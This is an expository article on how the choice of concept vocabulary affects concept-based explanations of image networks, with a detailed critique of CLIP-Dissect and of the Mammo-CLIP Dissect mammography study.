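# Ambiguous Concept Sets and the Evaluation of Concept-Based Explanations

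## How a list of terms becomes an explanation

A concept-based explanation explains a neural network, or part of one, in terms of properties that people have names for, such as "striped" or "calcification". The main alternative is a heatmap, which marks the pixels that mattered for a prediction but leaves the viewer to work out what they show. In many concept-based methods, a researcher lists the names beforehand, and the explanation can use only names from that list, which is called the concept set. Each entry in the list is a term, and the concept is what the term means.

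*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that sorts photographs by scene and outputs "bedroom" for one picture. The explanation is a weighted sum over 37 visible things, including plus 4.2 for a bed, minus 1.5 for a coffee table, minus 1.3 for a sofa and plus 0.8 for a windowpane. Most of the terms are roughly what a person might say, but few people would offer sky, which has a weight of plus 1.3, as a reason for calling a room a bedroom. To get the weights, a researcher runs the network on a set of probe images, in which people have marked the concepts, and fits the marks to the network's outputs. The explanation depends a good deal on which probe images the researcher uses. When Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same network with a different collection, "bed" stayed at the top of the general explanation for bedrooms,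 but "frame", "wood", "sofa" and "bedclothes" replaced "cup", "tapestry", "lamp" and "blind".

### Naming units and building bottlenecks

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes post-hoc methods, in which researchers introduce concepts after training, from ante-hoc methods, in which they introduce them before training.

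After training, the network is fixed, and the task is to find terms that match what its units do. A unit is any part of the network that outputs one number per input. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, include single neurons, channels of a convolutional network, weighted combinations of neurons, and the features of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits a layer's activity into separate components). They consider an explanation of a unit good if it tells a person which inputs produce a high activation and which do not.

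The other approach is to build the concepts into the classifier. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a score for each concept and then predicts the class from those scores alone. Kůr and colleagues define a concept as a function from inputs to the interval from 0 to 1, where 0 means absent and 1 means present. A bottleneck model with $k$ concepts is then a composition $f = g \circ h$, where $h(x) = (c_1(x), \dots, c_k(x))$ lists the concept scores for input $x$ and $g$ turns those scores into a prediction. For example, such a model might classify an image as a vehicle because its score for "wheels" is high.

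A bad list of terms causes different problems in the two settings. If a researcher misnames a unit after training, the description is wrong, but the network's behavior doesn't change. In a bottleneck, each term labels a part of the classifier that helps produce the prediction, so a meaningless or duplicated term becomes part of how the model predicts.

### The CLIP-Dissect procedure

Network Dissection, an early method for naming units, could only use concepts that people had outlined pixel by pixel in images. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed this limit by using CLIP, a vision-language model trained on pairs of images and captions to place matching pairs close together in one space. CLIP serves as the dissector, the model that determines which terms fit which images, by computing their similarity in that space, so no one has to label the images. The default concept set was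 the 20,000 most common English words, and users can change it by editing a text file. Without labelling, no step requires anyone to check whether the images can show what the terms describe.

The procedure takes a network, $N$ probe images and $M$ terms, and has three steps.

1. The dissector converts each probe image $x_i$ into a vector $I_i$ and each term $t_j$ into a vector $T_j$. Their inner products fill a matrix $P$ with $N$ rows and $M$ columns, $P_{ij} = I_i \cdot T_j$. One column records how well one term fits each of the images. The network under study plays no part in this step.
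2. The researcher runs the network on the same images and records the activations. If a unit produces a map over the image, the mean of the map stands for it. Unit $k$ ends up with a vector $q_k$ of $N$ numbers, one per image.
3. A similarity function compares $q_k$ with every column of $P$, and the term with the highest similarity becomes the unit's label.

The choice of similarity function matters a lot. Plain cosine similarity did badly, probably, as Oikarinen and Weng suggest, because it gives too much weight to the many images that leave a unit quiet. Their preferred function is SoftWPMI, short for soft weighted pointwise mutual information:

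$$\text{sim}(t_m, q_k) = \sum_{i} \log\bigl(1 + w_{ik}\,(p(t_m \mid x_i) - 1)\bigr) \;-\; \lambda \log p(t_m)$$

The quantity $p(t_m \mid x_i)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to the term for image $x_i$ when it has to divide a total of 1 among all the terms in the list:

$$p(t_m \mid x_i) = \frac{e^{aP_{im}}}{\sum_j e^{aP_{ij}}}$$

The constant $a$, which is set to 10, controls how strongly this division favours the best-fitting terms. The probabilities add up to 1, so a term can lose probability on an image merely because the list contains another term that describes the image well.

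The weight $w_{ik}$ is the chance that image $x_i$ belongs to the set that shows what unit $k$ responds to. Oikarinen and Weng set it at 0.998 for the image with the highest activation, decreased it linearly to 0.97 for the hundredth, and set it to zero for every other image. An image with zero weight contributes $\log 1 = 0$. For the others, the weight limits how much a single image can lower a term's score. If a term has almost no probability on an image, that image contributes about $\log(1 - w_{ik})$, which is −6.2 at the top of the ranking and −3.5 at the hundredth place, so an image that doesn't fit the term lowers the score less near the hundredth place than at the top.

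The last part of the formula lowers the score of terms that would suit almost any unit. The procedure estimates $p(t_m)$ by averaging how well the term fits the top images of each unit in the layer. A vague term that fits them all has a high average, so its score is reduced more. The factor $\lambda$, here 1, sets the size of the reduction.

So a term's score for a unit depends on the unit itself, the other terms in the list, the other units in the layer and the choice of probe images. The third step always returns a label, because some column always fits best, even if the fit is poor.

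### Labels and counts

Researchers report the outcome in two ways. One is a label for each unit, usually with a score so that readers can discard weak labels. Oikarinen and Weng proposed a cutoff of 0.16, the lowest value at which the labels above it averaged 0.75 in human ratings, on a scale from 0 (poor match) to 1 (good match).

The other is a count of concepts, which *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) makes for each layer of a vision transformer. Because scores shift with the concept set and the probe images, the paper uses each layer's mean score as the cutoff instead of a fixed value. It then counts the distinct labels above that mean, so ten units labeled "blue" count as one concept. Across all the paper's models, only 1,450 of the 20,000 words in the list served as a label. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues, 2025) applies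 the procedure to breast X-rays and counts a term as learned if its score reaches the layer's mean over all units and terms. By that rule, the mammography network had learned 298 terms and missed 465.

Counting terms as "learned" or "missed" makes a stronger claim than labelling a unit, which only ranks one term above the rest of the list. Calling a term "missed" suggests that the network lacks something, but the 18,550 English words that never labelled a unit are surely not all gaps in what vision transformers represent. Many of them don't refer to anything visible, and others may have lost narrowly to a similar word. Calling a term "learned" is also unreliable when the threshold is the mean score. At least one score in any set reaches the mean, so the count for a single network can never be zero, even if every term fits poorly.

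### Three defects in a list

Salahuddin and colleagues name three weaknesses in their concept set that may confound the evaluation of a model, and all three apply well beyond mammography.

Two terms overlap when they mean the same or nearly the same thing, share a keyword, or name a class and its subclass. "Density" and "densities" overlap, for example. Each may be a good term on its own, but having both in the list causes trouble.

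Verifying a context-dependent term requires another view, an earlier image or a sequence. A "stable calcification", for example, is a calcium deposit that has not changed over time. An expert can see the deposit in a single mammogram but can't tell from it whether the deposit is stable.

Out-of-modality terms name things that the type of data being used cannot show. "Peri-implant fluid", fluid around a breast implant, is visible on ultrasound and MRI but not on a mammogram. If a unit gets this label from mammograms, something other than the fluid produced the match, probably the word "implant".

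One term can have several defects. For example, "stable calcification" is context-dependent and shares a keyword with every other calcification term in the list. The dissector still computes an inner product for any string of text and any image, so $P$ contains a value even where a term does not apply.

### Five pictures and two words for one thing

An invented example with five photographs, a list of three terms and a layer of two units shows how overlap affects a score. The middle columns of the table are the matrix $P$, and the last two are the units' activations.

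| Probe image | "sofa" | "couch" | "tree" | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Waiting room | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Bedroom with a sofa | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Park | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Forest | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.85 |

Unit A clearly responds to sofas and unit B to trees. The score still has $a = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, but it now includes only the top two images of each unit, at full weight. For unit A, these are the living room and the waiting room. "Couch" then scores 0.645, "sofa" 0.640 and "tree" −4.30, so unit A's label is "couch".

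Suppose that slightly different lighting in the bedroom picture raises unit A's activation there from 0.70 to 0.72. The bedroom then displaces the waiting room from the top two, "sofa" scores 0.647 against 0.637 for "couch", and the label changes from "couch" to "sofa". Unit A still responds to sofas, but the columns for the two words are so nearly equal that a trivial change in one picture is enough to change the label.

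The counts are worse. With the original activations, a count of distinct labels records "couch" and "tree" as learned and "sofa" as missed, although the network clearly detects sofas. A count of terms at or above the mean is too high. The six scores in the layer (three terms for each of two units) have a mean of −1.16, and each term has at least one score above it, so the count is three learned concepts when the layer separates two kinds of thing. Deleting "couch" from the list raises the score of "sofa" from 0.640 to 0.675, even though the network and the pictures are unchanged. This effect shrinks in a list of thousands, where one extra entry takes little probability from the others, but a longer list does not break the tie.

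Real labels do vary like this. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) drew 100 random resamples of the probe images and ran CLIP-Dissect on each. On average, a unit's most frequent label appeared in 66.9% of the runs for the image network ResNet-50, 51.2% for ViT-B/16 and 53.7% for ConvNeXt. Covering 90% of the runs took three to six terms per unit. Near-synonyms cannot be the whole reason, since a unit may respond to several unrelated things, or to nothing that the list describes. Labels from another method, Network Dissection, also varied, with the most frequent one appearing in 79.2% of the runs for ResNet-50, 91.3% for ViT-B/16 and only 27.8% for ConvNeXt. In an earlier test of Network Dissection, *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) added faint random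 noise, with a standard deviation of 0.02, to the probe images, and the assigned concept changed for up to 28% of the units in deeper layers.

Theory gives a reason to single out near-synonyms all the same. Yan and colleagues prove a guarantee for their resampling method on the assumption that the right concept beats every other term by some margin $\Delta$. For many common similarity measures, the chance of a wrong label in one run is then at most

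$$|C|\, e^{-\Delta^2 N / 4Q^2}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of terms, $N$ the number of probe images and $Q$ a constant that depends on the measure. Halve the margin and it takes four times as many images to keep the exponent where it was. With two exact synonyms the margin is zero, the bound equals the number of terms in the list, and a probability bound above 1 is no guarantee at all. More pictures will not help.

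Besides chance, word frequency may affect which synonym is chosen. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that vision-language models recognise a concept better when the prompt uses its most frequent synonym. A dissector might therefore choose "couch" or "sofa" because of how often each word occurred in its training captions, which has nothing to do with the network under study.

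The toy example suggests a rough test of whether a concept-based score measures the model or the list of terms. If we reword the list without changing its meaning, and keep the network and images fixed, any change in the score comes from the list.

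## Mammo-CLIP Dissect, 763 terms tested on single mammograms

In September 2025, Salahuddin and colleagues applied CLIP-Dissect to networks that read mammograms. They wanted to know whether a network trained on mammograms learns more mammography concepts than one trained on photographs, how fine-tuning (further training for one task) changes those concepts, and which concepts a network misses. Their answers are mostly counts of terms, so the results depend heavily on the list of terms tested.

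Two radiologists helped build the set of 763 terms. Of these, 369 are mammography terms, a mix of single words and short phrases. They come from BI-RADS (the standard vocabulary for breast imaging reports), recorded findings, synthetic reports and the radiologists' suggestions. The team sorted them into 22 subcategories and then into five broad categories that follow the order of a radiologist's work: anatomy, locations, findings, interpretations, and action or follow-up. The other 394 terms are everyday words for materials, objects, colours and natural things, taken from the 20,000 common English words that CLIP-Dissect uses by default.

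Some entries look doubtful before anyone runs a network. "Extremely" is listed separately from "extremely dense", and it is hard to say what it would look like in an image. The category "action or follow-up" covers what happens after a doctor has read the images, which a mammogram presumably can't show.

### A dissector that contains the network

The dissector is Mammo-CLIP, a vision-language model for breast X-rays. *Mammo-CLIP* (2024) presents it as a way to improve generalisation, data efficiency and interpretability in mammography. Its image encoder is EfficientNet-B5, a convolutional network, and its text encoder is BioClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text. In the main experiments, the network under study is always a version of that image encoder.

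| Network under study | Training | Dissector |
|---|---|---|
| General | Photographs only | The same image encoder, plus a text encoder trained on biomedical text |
| Mammography | As above, then mammograms paired with reports | The same image encoder, plus the text encoder trained with it |
| Four classifiers | As above, then one classification task each | The mammography network and its text encoder |

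The probe images come from VinDr-Mammo, a public collection of 20,000 mammograms, part of which was also used to train the mammography network. VinDr-Mammo has no radiology reports, so Mammo-CLIP's developers generated text for it by filling templates with the annotated findings. Salahuddin and colleagues took some of their terms from these synthetic reports, so the dissector had probably been trained on some of the list's exact wording, paired with very similar images.

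The shared encoder is a bigger problem. CLIP-Dissect compares a unit's activations with the dissector's judgment of which images fit a term. When the unit belongs to the dissector's own image encoder, its activations help to produce that judgment. Suppose that a linear map turns the averaged output of the last layer into the image vector, as in many models of this type. Leaving out normalisation, the fit between image $x_i$ and term $t_j$ is then

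$$P_{ij} = \sum_k q_k(x_i)\,(u_k \cdot T_j)$$

where $q_k(x_i)$ is the activation of unit $k$, $u_k$ is the direction in which that unit moves the image vector, and $T_j$ is the vector of the term. Each unit's activation is one of the summands in the column that the method compares it with. The comparison can still reveal which terms the text encoder links to which units. But if the encoder mistakes a blood vessel for a calcification, the unit and the dissector will make the same mistake, and the agreement between them will look like a good label.

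The comparison with the general network has a different weakness. It uses an image encoder trained on photographs and a text encoder trained on biomedical text, and Salahuddin and colleagues describe no training that aligned the two in one space. Without that training, an inner product between an image vector and a text vector means very little. The general network received labels such as "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet" on mammograms, and Salahuddin and colleagues take this as a sign that it had not learned to represent mammography. But unaligned encoders could well produce such labels whatever the network had learned.

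A fairer test would keep the same dissector and change only the network. An appendix to the study compares these two networks this way, using ordinary CLIP as the dissector and 5,000 photographs as probe images. The general network scored higher on both everyday words and mammography terms. Since the photographs contain no mammograms, this is hardly evidence that the network has learned mammography concepts. The count can therefore include mammography terms that were matched to a network using only unrelated photographs.

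### What the mean threshold lets through

Salahuddin and colleagues took the idea of a mean threshold from Dorszewski and colleagues but describe a different mean. Dorszewski and colleagues averaged one score per unit, that of its label, and got means of about 0.17 to 0.21. Salahuddin and colleagues average the scores for every unit-term pair.

Taken literally, a rule that counts a term as learned once it reaches this mean would count them all. Write $r_{mk}$ for how well term $m$ fits the top images of unit $k$, and $K$ for the number of units in the layer. With $\lambda = 1$, which is the study's setting, the SoftWPMI score becomes

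$$\text{sim}(t_m, q_k) = \log r_{mk} - \log\Bigl(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_{mj}\Bigr)$$

A term's best fit is at least as good as its average fit, so its highest score is zero or more. The average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so each term's mean score over the units is zero or less. The mean over all units and terms is therefore zero or less, so every term scores at least that mean on at least one unit.

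Yet the study reports 465 missed terms, so the count must involve some further condition. Most likely, a term must also be the label of at least one unit, as in Dorszewski and colleagues' count. If so, a term can be counted as missed because an overlapping term was chosen as the label instead. "Amorphous" and "amorphous calcification" are both in the list, and if every unit that responds to such calcifications is labeled "amorphous", then "amorphous calcification" is counted as missed.

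The everyday words affect the threshold too. They make up 394 of the 763 terms, so they supply 52% of the scores in a mean over all pairs. In the toy example with sofas and trees, adding the term "goblet" with the same poor fit, 0.10, on all five photographs raises the mean score from −1.16 to −0.90, although the network and the pictures are unchanged. "Goblet" also scores 0.33 for the unit that responds to trees, well above the mean, because the score only measures whether a term fits one unit better than it fits the others. "Goblet" gets a larger share of the probability on the tree pictures (about 9%), where one other term fits well, than on the sofa pictures (about 6%), where two do. A rule that counts only labels would exclude "goblet" here, since "tree" scores 0.69 for that unit, but in a layer with hundreds of units a stray word has many more chances to score highest for one of them.

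When Salahuddin and colleagues compare two networks, they use the higher of the two means as the threshold for both. This is meant to make the comparison fair, but it makes one network's result depend on the other network. In a supplementary test on a mixture of mammograms and photographs, no category of terms passed the threshold for the general network. A network's own mean can never give a count of zero, so the threshold must have come from the mammography network.

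### Neuron 242 and "stable calcification"

The paper examines two neurons in the last layer of the mammography network. The five best terms for neuron 242 are "benign skin calcification", "cluster calcification", "benign calcification", "stable calcification" and "secretory calcification". Its five most activating images all show several calcifications, which appear as bright spots.

A radiologist compared the five terms with the images and found three of them there: benign skin, cluster and benign calcifications. The images showed no secretory calcification, so that term is wrong. "Stable calcification" depends on context, so the radiologist couldn't confirm it or rule it out from single images.

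The unit probably responds to calcifications. The list has 79 calcification terms, about a tenth of the total, so five terms drawn at random would almost never all be about calcification. But the five terms are hardly independent evidence. If the text encoder places all phrases containing "calcification" close together, their columns in $P$ are nearly the same, and a unit that matches one will match the rest. The ranking within the group then depends on small differences that may have little to do with the kind of calcification in the image.

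Salahuddin and colleagues suggest roughly the same interpretation, that the model may put more weight on a keyword, here "calcification", than on the finer clinical meaning of the whole phrase. They also suspect a keyword match behind "asymmetrically enlarged lymph node", which their method assigned to the mammography network even though a single image can't show whether the term applies.

In discussing the missed terms, Mammo-CLIP Dissect describes individual neurons as "gravitating to single keywords", but the network under study only processes images. During dissection, words enter only through the text encoder. If "stable calcification" scores well because of its second word, the score mainly reflects the dissector's behavior and does not show that the unit confuses stable calcifications with others.

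Another possible explanation is that radiologists tend to write "stable" about calcifications that look harmless, and Mammo-CLIP learned an appearance that often goes with the word. The match would then carry some information about how the calcifications look, but none about whether they had changed. Replacing "stable" with "new" would help separate the two explanations. If "new calcification" scored just as well on the same images, the adjective would not be contributing to the match. Salahuddin and colleagues don't report such a test.

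### Neuron 451 and "peri-implant fluid"

For the other unit, neuron 451, the team used a different set of probe images, 84 mammograms from Emory University's EMBED collection, half of them showing breast implants. They chose implants because even a non-expert can recognise them. Four of the five images that activate the unit most contain an implant. According to the paper's results section, four of the unit's five best terms refer to implants, including "peri-implant fluid", but according to the discussion, all five share the implant keyword.

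The American College of Radiology's *BIRADS Reference Card* lists peri-implant fluid in its MRI vocabulary, along with "radial folds" and "subcapsular line". *Pictorial essay*, a guide to breast ultrasound, also mentions small amounts of this fluid around intact implants. Salahuddin and colleagues again attribute the match to a keyword, this time "implant".

The other two MRI terms fit this explanation. "Radial folds" and "subcapsular line" contain no word that commonly appears in mammography reports, and the network missed both. But these two results aren't directly comparable with the match for "peri-implant fluid", because they come from the VinDr-Mammo images and the match comes from a set in which half the images show implants.

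The implant test is fairly weak. If a unit's ranking of the 84 images had nothing to do with implants, its top five would still include at least four implant images about 18% of the time. The layer has at least 451 units, so around 80 of them would probably do as well by chance. The implant terms add some support, but less than four separate matches would, because they share a keyword.

The settings weaken the test further. The usual 100 top images are about 2% of the 4,095 images in the VinDr-Mammo test set. With only 84 images available, the team used all 84 as top images. Every unit therefore has the same top set, including images that barely activate it, and only the weights can distinguish units.

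The weights do preserve some of the difference. If they run from 0.998 to 0.97, as in the original method, raising a term's probability for an image from 0.05% to 1% adds about 1.57 to the term's score at the top of the ranking and about 0.26 at the bottom. The order of the images therefore still matters, but the many images at the bottom also contribute. A top set of ten or twenty images would have tested more directly what the unit responds to.

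### Recounting the missed terms

The mammography network missed 465 terms on the VinDr-Mammo test images, most of them everyday words. It missed 129 of the 369 mammography terms.

Salahuddin and colleagues then remove the 75 missed terms that appear among the learned ones in a slightly different form, leaving 54. They classify 24 of these as belonging to ultrasound or MRI. These counts give three quite different miss rates.

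| Mammography terms counted | Missed | Total | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 129 | 369 | 35% |
| Without the 75 reworded terms | 54 | 294 | 18% |
| Also without the 24 ultrasound and MRI terms | 30 | 270 | 11% |

The same network, tested on the same images, misses either a third or a ninth of the mammography terms, depending on how the list of terms is edited.

It would be tempting to take 11% as the corrected figure, since both deletions seem reasonable. But they apply only to the missed terms. The 240 learned mammography terms keep their duplicates, along with any term that a mammogram can't verify, such as "stable calcification". If $L$ is the number of learned terms that would survive the same two checks, the miss rate is

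$$\frac{30}{30 + L}$$

The rate is 11% if all 240 missed terms are counted and 23% if 100 are. If the checks removed the same share of learned terms as of missed ones, about 56 missed terms would remain and the rate would return to 35%. Nobody has published how many remained, so the true rate could be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

It could even lie a little below it, because the missed terms still overlap. Six of them contain "architectural" or "distortion" and probably all describe one finding, architectural distortion, which is a disturbance of the normal pattern of breast tissue. Counting them as one would leave 25 missed terms out of 265, or 9%. Salahuddin and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that the network fails on this finding because it is subtle and rare in the training data.

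The deletion of the 75 reworded terms is also hard to reconcile with the keyword explanation. If the network has learned "amorphous" and missed "amorphous calcification", the cleaning step drops the longer phrase on the grounds that the network already has the concept. But Mammo-CLIP Dissect itself warns, in discussing neuron 242, that a match with one word may not extend to the full phrase. In some of the 75 cases the two terms surely mean the same thing, as "density" and "densities" do, but in others the network may really have missed the longer term.

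The 24 terms from other kinds of imaging, which include "saline" and "silicone", also involve some judgment. *Medical Imaging of Inflammations and Infections of Breast Implants* describes saline and silicone implants as similar opacities on a mammogram, so a mammogram may show the implant without revealing its filling. Whether "silicone" is then an impossible term or only a difficult one depends on what the term is supposed to mean. Salahuddin and colleagues find the 24 misses reassuring because they suggest that the network mostly doesn't learn concepts from outside mammography. That seems fair for those 24 terms, but it leaves out the ultrasound and MRI terms that the network supposedly did learn, which the paper doesn't count.

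The everyday words give a rough idea of how often the method produces false matches. If 129 of the 465 missed terms were mammography terms, the network missed 336 of the 394 everyday words and learned the other 58, or 15%, even though it was given only mammograms. A few of these matches may be sensible, since a colour or a material could describe something in a mammogram. Most seem more simply explained as false matches, though Salahuddin and colleagues take them as evidence that the network still learns general concepts. The rate for mammography terms is much higher, at 65%, so the method does separate the two vocabularies. But a dissector trained on mammography reports would tend to favour mammography terms on any mammogram.

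The paper reports that the network captured more terms than it missed in all five mammography categories, including "action or follow-up". This also suggests that "learned" is too strong a word, since a network might well respond to the kinds of finding that lead to a follow-up without having learned the concept of a follow-up.

### Seven calcification shapes against four

To study fine-tuning, Salahuddin and colleagues trained four classifiers from the mammography network, for breast density, cancer category, masses and suspicious calcifications. Of the two yes-or-no classifiers, the one for calcifications was more accurate, with an area under the curve of 0.975 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), against 0.874 for masses. Fine-tuning for calcifications produced more calcification terms in the middle and last layers, but fine-tuning for masses left the number of mass terms about the same,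 and fine-tuning for density slightly reduced the number of density terms.

In the last layer, the two networks had the same number of terms for suspicious calcifications but differed in terms for calcification shape. The paper reports seven shape terms for the fine-tuned network and four for the base network, but the accompanying table lists only three for the base network: suture calcification, amorphous calcification and "rod-like". The seven for the fine-tuned network are calcifications in a mass and dystrophic, skin, diffusely scattered punctate, secretory, rim-like and eggshell calcification. Since most of these seven are harmless types and amorphous calcification can be a sign of cancer, the paper suggests that fine-tuning may improve recognition of some benign findings but reduce coverage of other important ones.

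A difference of three or four terms is small, and the seven terms do not describe seven separate shapes. "Rim-like" and "eggshell" both describe a thin shell of calcium around a rounded centre, and "calcifications in a mass" gives a location. The American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Manual* (2025) merges dystrophic calcifications, formerly a separate type, into "coarse", so the official vocabulary would now divide these terms differently.

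The comparison lists "secretory calcification" as unique to the fine-tuned network, yet it is one of the five best terms for neuron 242, in the last layer of the base network. The shared threshold could explain this, since the fine-tuned networks have higher means and the base network must meet the higher of the two. Alternatively, the comparison may count only each unit's label, its top term, and "secretory calcification" may never have come first for any unit of the base network. In either case, the base network had a unit that matched the term fairly well. The radiologist had also found no secretory calcification in that unit's top images, so it isn't clear that either network should be credited with the concept.

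The apparent loss of amorphous calcification is just as uncertain. The list also contains "amorphous" as a separate term, and the table shows only terms matched by one network and not the other, so it would leave out "amorphous" if both networks matched it. In that case, the fine-tuned network may still have the concept even though it no longer matches the full phrase.

After consulting their radiologists, Salahuddin and colleagues offer two explanations for this result. Benign calcifications can be larger and denser than malignant ones, which would make them easier for a network to detect. Alternatively, the shift may only reflect the keyword "calcification". The published counts are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The difference between seven and four may also be noise, since resampling ordinary photographs often changed the labels produced by Oikarinen and Weng's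 method. Repeating the analysis on resampled probe images would at least show whether it is.

*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) provides better evidence that fine-tuning changes something, because it doesn't depend on a list of terms. Nakka trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of Mammo-CLIP and used the image annotations in VinDr-Mammo to find features that are active when a mass or a suspicious calcification is present. After fine-tuning, the average activations for images with and without suspicious calcifications were further apart. Seven of the ten features most active for this finding responded strongly inside the regions annotators had marked. Prediction accuracy fell sharply when Nakka switched off more than the top ten features, so these features matter to the output. Mammo-CLIP Dissect includes no comparable test of whether its labelled units affect the output.

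Nakka's comparison slightly favours the fine-tuned network, because the autoencoder was trained on that network's activations and then applied to both networks. It also covers only two broad findings, so it can't confirm that a network distinguishes eggshell from secretory calcifications. One of the features that stayed active in both networks corresponded to a background region. CLIP-Dissect would not reveal this, because it averages each unit's activity over the whole image and so discards where the unit was active.

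### The stated limits and a reproduction in Oslo

After naming the three defects in their list, Salahuddin and colleagues recommend refining concept sets to reduce ambiguity. They include "asymmetry", which normally requires comparing the two breasts, among the terms that need more than one view. They maintain that the framework still gives valuable insight into how units and concepts relate, which is probably right for broad questions such as whether some unit responds to calcifications. But the conclusion that the network captures most mammography concepts depends on the counts, and the paper doesn't recalculate them with the defective terms removed from both the number captured and the total.

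The Norwegian Computing Center (Norsk Regnesentral), a research institute in Oslo, later reproduced key results of the study. Two of the original authors, Michael Kampffmeyer and Robert Jenssen, list it among their affiliations. The reproduction used the Mammo-CLIP image encoder and a curated mammography vocabulary, and it confirmed that clinically meaningful concepts emerge from layer to layer as expected. This is evidence that the procedure gives repeatable results. It can't show that the labels are correct, because a faithful repetition would also reproduce labels that come from keyword matches or can't be verified.

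Norsk Regnesentral also applied the method to its own classifier, a ResNet101 network from a breast screening project. This network showed weaker agreement with the terms than Mammo-CLIP did, and more of its labels were everyday words. The institute links the difference to the lack of training on text, and suggests that networks trained only on images may give clinicians less interpretable explanations. But if Mammo-CLIP was again the dissector, as the framework's name implies, its units would have had an advantage over any outside network because the dissector was built on their own activations, and this could explain the difference. The institute also did not measure the ResNet101 classifier's accuracy on the probe images, so a poor fit to those images could account for some of the gap.

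## Naming the same neurons from different vocabularies

The mammography study used a single list, so the list's effect on the results could be calculated only by arithmetic. Work on ordinary photographs allows a more direct comparison, because several groups have named the same neurons from more than one vocabulary. The neurons stay the same between runs, so the differences in the labels can't come from them.

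### Broden and the overlap score

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) combined five collections of labelled images into one dataset, Broden, with 1,197 terms for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. In most of the images, people had outlined each thing pixel by pixel. Texture and scene labels apply to a whole image, and software assigned the colour labels.

For each unit $k$, the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. It enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image $x$ and marks the region above that level, $M_k(x)$. It then compares this region with $L_c(x)$, the region labelled with concept $c$, using a score called intersection over union:

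$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The score is 1 if the regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04. If a unit exceeds this threshold for several concepts, it is labeled only with the highest-scoring one. A layer's result is its number of unique detectors, which is the number of distinct labels among its units.

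Some terms can't reach even the low threshold of 0.04. The marked region covers about 0.5% of the pixels, so a concept that covers more than 12.5% of them would score below 0.04 even if every marked pixel fell inside it. A concept that covers less than 0.02% would also score below 0.04. These limits are approximate because the sums leave out images that have no label of the concept's category. A term's score therefore depends on how much of the images people outlined under that word, as well as on what the unit detects.

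The way a dataset treats synonyms can change a unit's score. Suppose that half the buses in a dataset are labeled "bus" and the other half "autobus". A unit that marked every bus perfectly would score 0.5 for each word, but 1 if the labels were merged. Broden merged labels that share a synonym and ignored positional distinctions such as "left" and "top". A blacklist of 29 overly general synonyms, such as "machine" for "car", prevented excessive merging, and a term needed at least 10 sample images to be kept.

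The rule doesn't remove all overlap. A black pixel that one source labels "left front cat leg" gets the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". The published counts for the six categories also add up to 1,376, above the total of 1,197, presumably because some words belong to more than one category.

Bau and colleagues warn that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept that Broden lacks. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) repeats the warning and states that the results depend on the vocabulary. A test with human raters shows the effect. Among units that people could interpret, the raters accepted 71% of the method's labels in the last convolutional layer of a scene network but only 37% in the first. Bau and colleagues attribute the low figure to Broden's colours and textures, which suited only a minority of the units in that layer.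 Broden has 11 colours and 47 textures, compared with 584 objects.

The same imbalance could affect the common finding that deeper layers contain more concepts. Dorszewski and colleagues report this for vision transformers, and in the first layer of one model, 19 neurons were labelled "green". The words used as labels in their study include 45 for colours, 74 for textures or materials, and 449 for objects or machines. Early layers may well have less variety, but 19 neurons that each responded to a different kind of green edge would also count as one concept, because English has few common words to tell them apart.

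Comparisons between networks can have a similar problem. Bau and colleagues found more unique detectors in networks trained on Places (scenes) than in those trained on ImageNet (objects), and suggest that learning scenes encourages object detectors because a scene contains many objects. That is plausible, but Broden's terms also match Places better. Oikarinen and Weng found 267 of the 365 class names in one version of Places among Broden's terms, and note that ImageNet's class names are missing. If a network had separate units for a hundred dog breeds, they would probably all be labeled "dog" under Broden and count as one unique detector.

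Another experiment in the 2017 paper largely avoids this problem. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer, which mixes the units together but loses no information, and the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. The vocabulary, the pictures and what the layer could distinguish all stayed the same, so the drop is evidence about how the network arranges its concepts.

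### Plants, potted plants and pool tables

Ramaswamy and colleagues ran Network Dissection on one scene classifier twice, once with the ADE20k part of Broden (19,733 images) and once with the Pascal part (10,103 images). In the layer they examined, 123 neurons passed the 0.04 threshold with both. According to the main text, 60 of these got very different labels. The appendix gives 69, which suggests that "very different" was partly a matter of judgment.

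Some of the other differences are only in wording. Neuron 386 is labeled "autobus" in ADE20k and "bus" in Pascal, the kind of pair that Broden's merging rule should have caught. Neuron 9 is labeled "plant" in one and "potted plant" in the other, a class and its subclass. The appendix lists all 123 pairs of labels, so readers can count the agreements under stricter and looser rules.

| What counts as agreement | Neurons | Share of 123 |
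|---|---|---|
| The identical word | 24 | 20% |
| Also plain synonyms, such as "plane" and "airplane" | 32 | 26% |
| Also "plant" and "potted plant" | 37 | 30% |
| All pairs not called very different in the appendix | 54 | 44% |
| All pairs not called very different in the main text | 63 | 51% |

The last two rows use a loose standard for similarity. For example, Ramaswamy and colleagues count "runway" and "airplane" as similar, although these are different things that often appear together.

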